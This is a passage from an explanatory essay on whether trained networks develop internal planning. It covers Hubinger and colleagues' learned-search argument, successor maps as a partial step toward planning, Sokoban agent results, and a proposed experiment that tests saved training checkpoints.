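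These considerations are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues do not estimate how much each one matters. They wrote in 2019 that most learned systems probably relied on rules of thumb, partly because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They expected learned search to appear mainly in more advanced systems. The Sokoban results have since shown that a fairly small network can learn to construct plans, although it may not compare them by value, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

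### Successor maps as a partial step

Most training methods improve a network through many small changes. A planner that works only once all its parts are in place would be hard to produce this way, because the early parts would bring no reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of a search algorithm may have to exist before performance improves at all.

The successor representation shows that a method between cached values and full planning can be useful by itself. An agent can learn *M*, the table of expected future visits, with much the same rule it uses to learn cached values. AIhub's article on the subject also argues that the line between model-based and model-free methods is less clear than it first appears.

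An agent with cached values could handle none of the three changes to the small maze described earlier. An agent with a learned *M* could handle one, an agent that recomputed *M* could handle two, and a full planner could handle all three. Since each method improves on the last, a gradual route from cached values to planning is at least conceivable.

However, the intermediate methods bring more reward only if such changes occur during training. In a maze that never changes, all four agents eventually turn left and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour planning.

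An agent's development can also stop at a useful intermediate step. Suppose 90% of changes affect only the value of food in places the agent already visits. An agent with *M* handles all of these, so full planning can improve its choices in only the remaining 10%. If planning also uses scarce capacity or time, training may never go beyond *M*.

There is also no direct evidence that networks pass through this stage. Researchers designed the agents that use *M*, and evidence that adult animals use something like it does not show what came before or after. The Sokoban network's plans resemble *M* in that they mark which squares the player will visit. But the network builds new plans for each board, and the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found extends routes from square to square without needing a stored table of long-range predictions.

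Researchers could look for such a stage by saving copies of a network throughout training and testing each copy on the three kinds of change. If the network develops something like *M* before it learns to plan, it should adjust to changed rewards well before it adjusts to changed transitions or to new rewards in neglected places. A planner that is merely slow to learn new transitions could produce a similar pattern, so researchers would also have to look for long-range predictions in the network's activity and check that erasing them impairs the early copies.
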